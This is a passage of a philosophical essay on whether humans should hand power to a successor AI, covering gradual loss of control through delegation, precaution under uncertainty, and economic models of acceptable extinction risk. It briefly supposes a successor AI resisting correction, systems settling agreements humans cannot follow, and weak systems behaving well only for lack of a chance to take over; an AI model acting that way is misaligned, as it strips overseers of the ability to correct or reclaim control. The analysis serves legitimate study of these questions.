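In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball defends human rule on different grounds. He doesn't expect us to remain the cleverest beings, so he bases the case for our primacy on our past. Humans, he argues, built civilisation from nothing, discovered law and ethics, and are stewards of what earlier generations left them. The title refers to a shared belief that humans will inevitably stop being the main force in the world's affairs. OpenAI published the essay in November 2026 with a note that the views are his own, a month after he gave it as a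 lecture at Harvard.

Even if an AI were proven to make better decisions, humans would still have built civilisation, so the argument from history would still stand. But the fact that our ancestors built something doesn't show that we should control it forever. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI* objects that Ball gives virtue and value no role in the society he wants. Our history includes slavery as well as law, and without virtue and value it is hard to say which parts deserve to continue.

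Stewardship is more vulnerable because a steward looks after something for the sake of others. If an AI would take better care of civilisation, a good steward might have to consider giving it the job. Ball could say that part of what we have inherited is the activity of arguing about how to live, which nobody can preserve by doing it for us. The claim would then be that people ought to take part, even if they do it badly.

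Ball also says that he doesn't lose his standing as a citizen because his neighbour has better judgement. This is his best argument, and it would hold even if an AI were proven to make better decisions. But if standing doesn't depend on intelligence, it is hard to see why it should depend on species. Conscious AIs with lives of their own might have it too. A human government that denied them any say would then look rather like an aristocracy, and Amodei's argument against autocracy would apply to it. Both men have good reasons for refusing to let AIs rule humans, but neither has shown that humans should always rule AIs.

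### How delegation becomes handover

Amodei is right to distinguish tasks from government. An AI that designs a cancer drug does something very hard without ruling anyone, but an AI that decides who gets the drug when there isn't enough has power over people, even if the decision is simple. The distinction therefore doesn't depend on how difficult or important the task is. It is more useful to ask whether people can still check the AI's decisions, overrule them and take the job back. If they can't, they have handed over authority rather than delegated a task, regardless of the legal arrangement.

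A town council might ask an AI to draft its budget. At first the councillors change a lot of the draft, but their changes often turn out badly and voters blame them, so they make fewer. The accountants who used to write the budget retire, and the council sees no reason to replace them. Neighbouring towns use AIs as well, and the systems settle shared costs overnight in agreements that no councillor can follow. Ten years later the council still votes every spring, but it has lost its power without ever deciding to give it up, because nobody there could write another budget and rejecting this one would close the schools.

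Ball describes something similar in business. If human managers only slow a company down, its owners have a strong incentive to let AIs run it, and competitors have to follow. Humans could lose control of the economy this way even if each owner's choice makes sense, no owner wants that outcome, and no AI rebels.

This is also a problem for Bentham's Bulldog. His six conditions are meant for people who are about to hand over power, but the councillors would never have known when to apply them. He expects even a gradual handover to involve some distinct decisions, because somebody would eventually have to give AIs control of the legal system. But judges who signed whatever an AI drafted could give it that control without any new law. His other suggestion, that companies and governments should make AIs virtuous in advance, would be more useful, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the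 handover.

People may already have begun handing decisions over to AIs in AI research. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic said Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its code in September 2026. Engineers who assign and check that work are still delegating it, but if they no longer understood the next model, they would have lost control of a system that might shape many later decisions. Amodei says that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build a series of leading models without meaningful human supervision or understanding, and that people may want to limit the process.

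Practice can help people stay able to take a job back. In 2013 the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic systems could weaken the skills they would need in an emergency. A council could write one budget in five without AI, but that budget would probably be worse, and a company that took the same precaution might lose business to one that didn't.

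### Whether anyone has an alternative

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that no AI company has a stable alternative to handover. He thinks most of their leaders know that people don't want handover, but that the alternatives these leaders suggest would be worse or would soon fall apart. Not building superintelligent AI is the only alternative he knows of that is less doomed than handover.

The companies' statements give this charge some support. Altman and Wang said what they opposed, not how they would prevent it. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* says that human institutions should keep the leading role in world affairs, but stating a principle doesn't keep the councillors able to write a budget. Ball admits it is hard to describe how humans could stay in charge alongside far more intelligent machines. At Harvard he took some comfort that AI had caused less unemployment than believers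 in the silent consensus would have predicted. That is a reason to doubt their timing, but today's AI still needs people for much of its work. According to The Harvard Crimson, he accepted that if fully automated companies began to outcompete human-run ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

People outside the companies have proposed more definite plans. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that we should not build superintelligence and suggests what to build instead. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues propose a slower route in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox describe. The United States and China would agree to ban runaway improvement of AI and check compliance. Superintelligence would arrive in 2040, after a decade spent making AI safe, spreading its power widely and keeping the process reversible.

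Plan A would only postpone the question of handover, since people in 2040 would still have to decide how much to let the new machines control. But they would have had years to revise their institutions and learn which jobs they could take back. A ban could also collapse, because each country would have to trust its inspections of the other for as long as anyone knew how to build the machines. The race would then start again, but humans would still decide how to respond.

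## Deciding when the consequences cannot be known

Years of delay would let people learn more about a successor before creating one, but they would still have to decide without knowing how it would turn out. People can be ignorant of the future in several ways, and a decision method that works for one kind of ignorance can fail for another.

### Three ways of not knowing

A gambler at a fair roulette wheel doesn't know where the ball will land, but she knows the odds. The economist Frank Knight called this situation "risk" in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). The gambler can compare bets by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results for each bet.

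Knight reserved the word "uncertainty" for cases where nobody knows the odds. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each holding a hundred balls. One has fifty red and fifty black, and the other has an unknown mixture of the two colours. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single estimate of the second urn's mixture explains this, because anyone who thinks it has fewer than fifty red balls should prefer that urn when betting on black. These people seem to dislike not knowing the odds.

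A person may also not know what she will come to value, like someone deciding whether to become a vampire in Paul's example.

People judging a successor mostly face uncertainty without known odds. Insurers can price fire cover because many houses have burned down, but no earlier species has built its own replacement. Some philosophers think a careful person can always express her uncertainty as a probability, and AI researchers do so when surveys ask them about extinction. But if one researcher says 2 per cent and another says 40, no record of past cases can show which is closer. Not knowing one's future values matters more to people who would live on, either merged with machines or ruled by them, than to people whom a successor would kill, since the dead have no future values.

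### Jonas and the bad forecast

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that modern technology had made this kind of ignorance a central problem for ethics. *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1973) starts from a chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at how humans plough the earth and net the creatures of the sea. Yet the earth stays "unwearied" and the sea keeps producing fish. Jonas thought older ethics took nature's resilience for granted. Its rules, such as loving your neighbour, concerned people who were alive at the same time and usually near each other. People needed no special knowledge to be good, and nobody blamed them for distant effects they hadn't intended.

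Modern technology has effects that spread across the planet, last for generations and often can't be undone. These effects also accumulate, so later people act in conditions the first inventors never faced, and past experience helps them little. Jonas concludes that we have a new duty to know what our actions will lead to. But our ability to predict lags behind our ability to act, so he says we must also recognise our ignorance and let it restrain us. He overstates the contrast with the past, since ancient farmers ruined soil and hunters wiped out whole species, though none of them could have ended humanity.

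In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979), Jonas turned this into a principle. Theis, in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*, paraphrases it as a demand that the effects of our actions be compatible with the permanence of true human life on earth. When forecasts conflict about something this important, Jonas says we should give the bad forecast priority over the good one. He has three reasons. First, a huge step has many ways to go wrong and few to go right, whereas evolution takes small steps and can tolerate mistakes. Second, technologies gain momentum, so we may be free to take the first step but not to refuse the next. Third, we might lose the inheritance that makes us able to judge gains and losses at all.

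Jonas also forbids us to gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole", as quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*. The word "essence" extends the ban beyond extinction. If a successor kept everyone alive as contented pets, humanity would still exist, but Jonas could say that the successor's makers had gambled away what makes a life human.

Jonas recommends a "heuristics of fear", which means deliberately imagining distant disasters. We often discover what we value only when something threatens it, so the exercise can teach us what we value as well as prepare us for danger. He says that people ought to be afraid for future generations. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, argues that this must mean more than that such fear would be fitting, useful or a sign of good character.

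Jonas argues for preserving humanity partly so that the world will go on containing beings who can take responsibility. Machines like those Shiller describes might take responsibility too, but under Jonas's rule about forecasts, we still shouldn't stake humanity on that possibility.

### Can caution forbid its own remedy?

The usual objection to such caution is that it forbids every option, because acting and failing to act both carry risks. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this argument against strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). A country that gives up nuclear power for safety may burn more coal, which also kills people. Suppose an engineered virus is about to kill everyone, and only an untested superintelligence could design a cure in time. A strong precautionary principle would forbid both switching it on and leaving it off, because either choice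 risks human extinction.

A forecast of disaster can also be absurd. If every imaginable disaster counted, a successionist could argue that humanity must build a successor at once in case hostile aliens arrive next year, and someone else could reply that the successor might attract the aliens.

Jonas has a partial answer. He allows a statesman to risk a nation's existence to avert a terrible evil, but not to win a wonderful future, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. This distinguishes the virus case, where humanity is already in danger and the superintelligence is an attempt to save it, from Shiller's plan for happier machines, which would end a species that could have carried on.

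The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives a more exact reply in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He argues that we should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only when we have no reliable odds, we care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options carry a realistic threat of outcomes we could hardly accept. The alien threat is not realistic, so it does not meet the last condition. In the virus case, caution guarantees no tolerable minimum, so the principle gives us no reason to leave the machine off.

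A decision to build a successor may well meet these conditions for a healthy person in a peaceful country, but it doesn't for someone with terminal cancer, who has a great deal to gain. A successionist who expects trillions of joyful minds will also deny that the possible gain matters little, so even the choice of a cautious rule depends partly on the standard we use to judge a successor.

### Too early to know, too late to change

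In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that makes any rule hard to apply. People can easily change a new technology, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He recalled that a British royal commission in the early twentieth century thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from unsurfaced roads. Nobody could have planned for traffic jams and suburbs without shops from that finding.

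Collingridge advised people to choose technologies whose faults show up early and are easy to correct, and to keep alternatives available, because he didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. The town council that could no longer write its own budget had ignored this advice. Its councillors would have learned about the AI's faults only once they couldn't do without it.

Irreversibility makes the second half of the dilemma much worse. A city built for cars can still close streets and lay tram lines, even if this takes decades. A successor that had taken power might resist correction, or leave nobody alive to attempt it. People usually learn to manage a technology by making mistakes, but they can't learn from a mistake that kills them all. They can first test weaker systems that they can still switch off, but a weak system may behave well only because it has no chance of taking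 over.

Delay can also have irreversible consequences. Deaths that occur while the world waits for a safe AI are permanent, and a government that sets up a worldwide system to enforce the delay may never dismantle it. But humanity can usually decide to end a delay, which was Christiano's reason for waiting.

### Cluelessness

A more radical doubt is that we know almost nothing about the consequences of anything we do. James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) gives the hypothetical example of a bandit in southern Germany in 100 BC who spares a pregnant woman, one of whose distant descendants is Hitler. Ordinary actions have similar effects, because even a brief delay can change when a couple conceives and therefore which child they have. That child's descendants go on to affect everyone else. If the right action is the one with the best consequences over all time, we have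 hardly any idea which action is right.

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), thinks some of our ignorance about consequences is harmless. If you help an old man across the road, you might cause a tyrant's birth, but you are just as likely to prevent one, so you can act on the benefit you foresee. It is harder to decide under what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, when we have reasons to expect large effects in both directions and don't know how to weigh them. For example, paying for mosquito nets saves children's lives, but it may also change the size of a population, for better or worse.

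Creating a successor is one of the hard cases. A successor might prevent wars or make them deadlier. A ten-year delay might let researchers make it safe, or let a more reckless government build it first. We can't assume these possibilities cancel out just because we can't measure them.

This uncertainty undermines arguments for caution and boldness equally when both depend on the distant future. A successionist who promises a galaxy full of happy machines a million years from now has no better grounds than a critic who promises the same for humans. We know more about close effects. If a successor kills eight billion people, we know a great deal about what is bad in that, whatever happens later. The case for accepting those deaths would have to rest on later benefits, which are much harder to foresee. Lenman concludes that we should doubt consequentialism, the view that only consequences make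 actions right or wrong, but he doesn't reject ethics as a whole. Someone who opposes killing on other grounds can accept everything he says about the distant future.

Cluelessness also gives us a reason to wait if waiting would make us less clueless. If we would learn nothing, it doesn't.

### An invented gamble, now or later

To illustrate how much learning can be worth, suppose that a future in which humans carry on without a successor is worth 50, one with a good successor is worth 100, and one with a bad successor is worth 0. Suppose also that nobody could remove the successor once it had power. If it has a 60 per cent chance of being good, building it now is worth 60 on average, which is better than the 50 from never building it.

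People could instead wait ten years, develop a test, and build a successor only if it passes. Waiting lowers the average by 5 points, because some people die whom a good successor would have saved. If 90 per cent of good successors and 20 per cent of bad ones pass, people have a 54 per cent chance of building a good successor, an 8 per cent chance of building a bad one, and a 38 per cent chance of building nothing. A good successor adds 54 points to the average and building nothing adds 19, so the average is 68 after subtracting 5 for the delay.

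The table shows the same choices for different chances that the successor is good.

| Choice | 20 per cent | 60 per cent | 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 20 | 60 | 90 |
| Never build | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wait, then follow the test | 46 | 68 | 84.5 |

If people don't know which column they are in, waiting is attractive because it falls at most 5.5 points short of the best choice, whereas building now can fall 30 short and never building can fall 40 short. Someone who looks only at the worst column would never build, since that guarantees 50 points. Jonas would probably agree, because people who follow the test still run some risk of creating a bad successor, and his ban applies even when the odds are good.

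Waiting has this advantage only because the choice is irreversible and the test is informative. If people could shut down a bad successor and return to their old lives, building now would be worth 80, minus any damage the successor had done. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that the chance to learn before an irreversible step has value in itself, even for people who don't mind taking risks. But if the test passed good and bad successors equally often, and the chance of a good one was 60 per cent, people who waited would get 55 at most, less than by building now.

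The value of waiting also depends on competition. If there were a 75 per cent chance that somebody else would build an untested successor during the delay, waiting would be worth only about 58. A company can use this as an excuse not to wait, but it is also a reason for companies to agree to wait together, which would lower that chance.

### Jones: how much risk is wealth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones uses two models to examine how much danger people should accept for the sake of faster growth. The figures here come from the 2023 working paper, which a journal published as an article in 2024.

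In his simpler model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent annual chance of human extinction. People can stop whenever they like. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about 250,000 dollars, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. They should run the AI for another year as long as

annual extinction risk × value of a year of life < annual growth,

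where the value of a year of life is a multiple of annual consumption. Today the left side is 1 per cent times six, or 6 per cent, which is less than 10, so they should go on. As they get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with extra spending, and they should stop when the multiple reaches ten.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with a number called gamma. Doubling someone's consumption reduces the value of an extra dollar to a half if gamma is 1, a quarter if it is 2, and an eighth if it is 3. If gamma is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If gamma is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and the total risk has reached 4 per cent.

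If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the left side starts at 12 per cent and they should never switch the AI on, for any of these values of gamma. Jones says he made up both risk figures. Nobody can currently tell a 1 per cent risk from a 2 per cent one, yet if gamma is 1, that difference determines whether they should run the AI for 40 years or never switch it on.

His richer model replaces the annual risk with a single gamble at the start. It also allows for a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite, and for medical advances that raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting in each case.

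| Gamma | 10 per cent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 per cent growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Infinite wealth is worth so little when gamma is 2 because well-being then has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, where death is 0, an average American's life today is worth 6 a year and no amount of money can raise it above 7. A gamble between 7 and 0 is better than a certain 6 only if the chance of 0 is below one in seven, or about 14 per cent. Ordinary growth would provide part of the gain without any gamble, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1 per cent. Longer lives make such a difference because, in the model, extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does.

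In Jones's model, people who care more about future generations accept less risk if AI only makes people richer, but far more if it also lengthens lives. With gamma at 2 and a very low discount rate, meaning that future well-being counts for nearly as much as present well-being, the acceptable risk in a singularity rises to 91 per cent. This happens because the model adds up well-being across all generations, and each later generation would also enjoy longer lives. It is hard to believe that anyone should take a nine-in-ten chance of ending humanity for this, which gives us a reason to doubt that adding up well-being is the right way to choose.

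Jones points out that his model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Parfit's comparison of the two wars suggests that many people would disagree. Jones also leaves out the option of delaying AI until it is safer. Tom Houlden's post *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (2024) adds pauses to the model. In August 2025 Houlden reported a mistake in his code and said that, in the corrected version, pausing is the best option in some cases.

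The model also assumes that a world without humans is worth nothing, which a successionist would dispute. If the successor's world were worth 3 a year on Jones's scale, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth would rise from 14 to 25 per cent, ignoring ordinary growth. If that world were full of suffering and worth minus 7, the acceptable risk would fall to about 7 per cent. The result therefore depends on a judgement about the successor, which the calculation can't replace.

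### Bostrom: waiting while people die

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone alive will die anyway without much better medicine. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would let them live with the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old, for about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it increases life expectancy when

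(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence could extend the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

That calculation allows only a choice between building now and never building. Bostrom then supposes that safety research reduces the risk each year, while people go on dying of other causes. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, in the version posted for online discussion, gives the best delay for different starting risks and rates of progress. Some of them are:

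| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays make sense only if the danger is high and research reduces it at a moderate rate. Most people now alive would die before very slow progress helped them, and very fast progress would make a long wait unnecessary. The earlier *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly compares the danger that waiting removes with the danger it adds. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish people would accept a higher risk.

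Bostrom's results are as sensitive to their assumptions as Jones's. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, the best delay in his table is zero. If people discount future years of life at 3 per cent a year, it rises to 29 years. If they also expect life to be twice as good afterwards, the best delay returns to zero.

He also models safety tests and finds that people should settle on a policy instead of a date, launching sooner if tests go well and later if they don't. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk, because people no longer delay systems that seem safe enough. This agrees with the invented gamble, where waiting is useful only if the results can change what people do.

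Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only existing people, and checking its arithmetic can't settle whether that is right. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström calls the paper's argument for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. In the paper's online discussion, one participant objects that such a narrow standard shouldn't guide society. The reply is that governments usually give little weight to people in the far future, and not much to living people in other countries. That may be true of how governments behave, but it doesn't show that they are right. Another reply in the discussion accepts that a sum of life-years leaves out things that existing people want, such as that the world not end.

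Bostrom agrees that other standards matter and doesn't claim that his calculations settle policy. He notes that his 2003 work reached a very different result by counting everyone who might ever live. By that standard, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. The comparison with surgery hides this difference, because a patient who dies in an operation leaves other people behind, whereas a failed superintelligence might leave no one. Superintelligence is proposed as a cure for ageing, but it might end humanity, while ageing kills individuals and has never threatened the species. The comparison hides this too, by making superintelligence look like an attempt to avert a disaster, the kind of gamble Jonas was most willing to allow.

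Bostrom suggests developing the technology quickly and then pausing before using it fully, because researchers could learn most by studying the finished system. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a little over a year. Collingridge's dilemma suggests that stopping would be hardest at that point, since companies would have spent fortunes on a machine that was ready to use. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including secret development elsewhere and a temporary ban that becomes permanent. He prefers that the leading company pause voluntarily for as long as its lead over its rivals lasts, but he thinks that lead is currently no more than a few months.

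## Who bears the consequences: living people, future people and the successor

In Bostrom's comparison with surgery, the patient who chooses the operation also gains or loses by it. With a successor, those who decide, those who gain and those who lose could all be different. The gains might go to a few companies, to people born in 2150 or to the machines, while the losses fall on people who had no part in the decision.

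### Living people and the payment that never comes

Economists have a standard way of judging changes that help some people and hurt others. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Suppose a new loom earns a mill owner an extra 1,000 pounds a year and costs the local weavers 600 pounds in wages. He could pay them 600 and keep 400, so the loom passes the test, even if he pays them nothing. Kaldor thought that whether the winners should pay was a separate, political question.

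The economist Amartya Sen objected that the test is either unnecessary or unconvincing. If the owner pays the weavers, nobody loses, and we can see without the test that the loom is an improvement. If he doesn't pay them, they have no reason to be consoled that he could have.

British workers went through something like this. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen reports that output per worker rose by about 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only about 12 per cent. Wars and a growing population also held wages down in this period, so machines weren't the only cause. Wages then caught up, rising by 123 per cent between 1840 and 1900 while output per worker rose by 90 per cent. But a girl who started work at ten in 1790 was sixty by 1840. The good wages of 1880 went to her grandchildren or great-grandchildren, who could not share them with her.

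Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, draws a different lesson from the industrial revolution. In remarks quoted by TIME, he says he is haunted by how late it reached the places where he grew up, and so he isn't worried about human-level AI arriving fast. Delay does harm people, and nobody can compensate those who die waiting. But Nadella is thinking of people who missed the benefits, not those who, like the mill girl, say they suffered to produce them.

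People killed by a successor can't be compensated, and most of us wouldn't accept certain death for any sum. But we do accept small risks for money, as window cleaners on tall buildings do, so perhaps a company could pay everyone in advance for a small risk of extinction. Suppose people want 1,000 dollars to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. At that rate, a 1 per cent risk would cost 100,000 dollars per person, or 800 trillion dollars for 8 billion people, which is roughly seven times what the world produces in a year. Poor people would settle for less, but only because they need the money more. And while a window cleaner's family would still have his wages if he fell, in an extinction they would die too.

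People who lived on under a successor could receive compensation, perhaps a generous income for life. Like the bargain over the solar system, this compensation would depend on the successor's continuing goodwill.

No one has asked the people who would bear the risk, either. TIME also reports that Musk, whose company xAI builds advanced AI, said in February 2025 that he saw a 20 per cent chance of human "annihilation" by AI. A person who accepts those odds for himself can't accept them on other people's behalf.

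### What people say when someone asks

An opinion poll can show whether builders would be acting against most people's wishes, but it isn't consent, because respondents haven't agreed to be bound by the result. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded and which campaigns for limits on AI, published a poll of 2,000 American adults. In it, 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation. The 64 per cent includes both people who would accept a safe superintelligence and people who would never accept one, so it doesn't show how many object to a successor as such.

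Psychologists have asked more directly about the end of humanity. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) adapted Parfit's comparison of peace with two wars. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who put them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. Someone who chooses the difference between the second and third thinks extinction is uniquely bad, much worse than the extra deaths alone would make it. The table shows the percentage who gave this answer in each version of the question.

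| What participants considered | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
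| People die, but any survivors' descendants would have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Most members of the public seem to have been thinking of the victims, which would explain why more of them found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras. The sterility case is the closest to Shiller's peaceful extinction, though Shiller wants people to choose extinction. Even in that case, most participants didn't find the end of humanity uniquely bad, and the difference between the American results for sterility and killing could be due to chance. The last column comes from only 65 people, recruited largely through networks of people who already cared about the subject.

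The happy future made the biggest difference, so people do care about what extinction would prevent once somebody describes it. But the same version of the question said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever. Machines might preserve both, and the answers don't show whether that would have changed anyone's mind. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The total view depends on a firm yes, but the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, only slightly on the side of yes.

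More recent surveys have had similar results. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 66 and 70 per cent of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within a century would be bad, between 6 and 9 per cent thought it would be good, and the rest thought it would be neither. The typical American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, and the typical Chinese participant put it at 15 per cent. Yet Americans ranked reducing the risk sixth out of eight public goals, behind health care and homelessness but ahead of better transport. Teaching participants to multiply probabilities by stakes didn't change how they set priorities.

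These samples are small, and people's guesses about such probabilities depend heavily on how the question is worded. Still, the results give a company little reason to expect that people would welcome their own replacement.

### A complaint from someone who would not have existed

People who haven't been born yet can't answer surveys, and it is hard to say what they could complain about. Parfit explained the second difficulty, which he named the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

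Suppose a government has to choose between two policies. Under the fast one, AIs run most of the economy within ten years. People alive now get rich, but by 2130 their descendants depend on systems that nobody can correct, and each descendant's life is worth 50 points. Under the slow one, the change takes sixty years, people alive now gain less, and each life in 2130 is worth 70 points. The two policies would lead people to different jobs and cities, where many would find different partners. Even couples who would meet under either policy would conceive at different times and so have different children. By 2130, hardly anyone alive under one policy would have existed under the other.

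Mei is alive in 2130 under the fast policy and has 50 points. She could not have had 70 under the slow policy, because someone else would have been born instead of her. Her life is worth living, so the fast policy hasn't made her worse off, and the same is true of everyone she knows. The slow policy seems plainly better for the people of 2130, yet nobody alive then under the fast policy can say that the slow one would have been better for them.

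Parfit thought this shouldn't make any moral difference. He suggested that if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would otherwise have lived. This principle favours the slow policy even if the alternative makes no particular person worse off. It is also close to Shiller's argument for replacement, because if we may compare Mei with someone who would have lived in her place, it isn't obvious why the replacement has to be human. The principle doesn't cover cases where the numbers differ, as they probably would with a successor. Parfit looked for a theory that would cover them and admitted that he hadn't found one.

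Another solution is to give Mei a complaint that doesn't depend on being worse off. In a 1982 article, the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who have a child only because a rich man has paid them to produce a slave. The child's life is worth living, and without the contract he wouldn't exist, but most of us think his parents have wronged him. Mei could likewise object to living under systems that nobody can correct, even though she owes her existence to the policy that created them. I think this answer is more promising, though it covers only serious wrongs and wouldn't help someone whose only grievance was having 69 points instead of 70.

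### If nobody is born

Mei can object to her situation, but if the fast policy had led to humanity's extinction in 2060, nobody would be alive in 2130 to object. Some philosophers hold that an act is wrong only if it wrongs someone who exists or will exist. If they considered only future people, these philosophers would have to judge extinction as blameless as the slow policy and less objectionable than leaving Mei under machines she can't correct.

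Elizabeth Finneron-Burns works through the consequences in *What’s wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She is a contractualist, which in the version developed by T. M. Scanlon means that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. They have to reject it on their own behalf, because of what it would do to them. She considers four possible reasons why extinction might be wrong:

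1. It would prevent millions of people from being born.
2. Rational life and civilisation would be lost.
3. Existing people would suffer pain or death.
4. Existing people would suffer psychological trauma.

She argues that a contractualist can accept only the third and fourth, because people who never exist have no point of view from which to reject anything, and the loss of civilisation counts only if it is a loss to someone.

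A contractualist can therefore object strongly to a successor that kills people. She can also refuse to weigh one person's death against small pleasures for billions of machines, since each objection has to come from an individual. She has no duty to create those machines either. But if everyone freely stopped having children, as Shiller recommends, she could object only to the last generation's distress. Her objection would then depend largely on whether Scheffler is right to guess that people would lose heart if nobody came after them.

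This is quite different from what ordinary people say. The reasons that participants in Coleman and colleagues' study endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations, and neither fits easily into Finneron-Burns's two reasons. The popularity of these reasons doesn't prove her wrong, but a theory that excludes them needs strong support from elsewhere.

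In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) challenge the assumption that merely possible people don't count. They think a contractualist can accept that a good life benefits the person who lives it, even though she wouldn't have been worse off if she had never existed. In a later paper, they point out that most people alive today would not have been born if the Cold War had ended in nuclear war. Yet we are grateful to those who prevented it, which is hard to explain if it isn't good for us to exist and have good lives.

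The example is persuasive about gratitude, but benefiting from something doesn't mean you had a claim to it. You can be grateful for a gift that nobody owed you. If possible people did have a claim to exist, possible machines with good lives would presumably have one too, and there could be far more of them. Appealing to possible people might therefore weaken the case against succession.

### One generation's power over the rest

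C. S. Lewis raised a different complaint on behalf of future people in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that humanity's so-called power over nature is really a power that some people have over others, with nature as the instrument. This includes power over people who come later, since every generation shapes the next. If one generation learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased, through eugenics and scientific education, everyone born afterwards would be "the patients of that power". Their ancestors might leave them wonderful machines, but would also have decided how they would use them. Even within that generation, Lewis expected a few hundred people to rule billions.

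Parents and teachers have always shaped the young, but Lewis thought they used to be bound by the same values they taught. He compared these earlier educators to grown birds teaching young ones to fly. The new educators would be more like poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

He exaggerates how much control any generation is likely to have over later ones. Victorian parents had strong views about how their great-grandchildren should behave, but their great-grandchildren did not live that way. A successor that nobody could remove would be a better example of such control than any he had. Its builders would set the terms on which everyone after them lived, and no election or change of fashion could undo their choice.

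Lewis's complaint also holds despite the non-identity problem, because Mei doesn't need to show that her life is worse than it would have been. She can say that people who died before she was born had no right to make a decision for her that she can never revisit. The same complaint applies to a generation that bans a successor forever, though a ban is easier to repeal.

### What the living owe the dead

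Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019) that human extinction would wrong the dead, even if everyone alive agreed to it. Their reason is that earlier generations gave up lives, limbs and livelihoods for posterity, and ending humanity would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. On this view, the dead can be wronged even though they have nothing left to lose and cannot give permission or be compensated.

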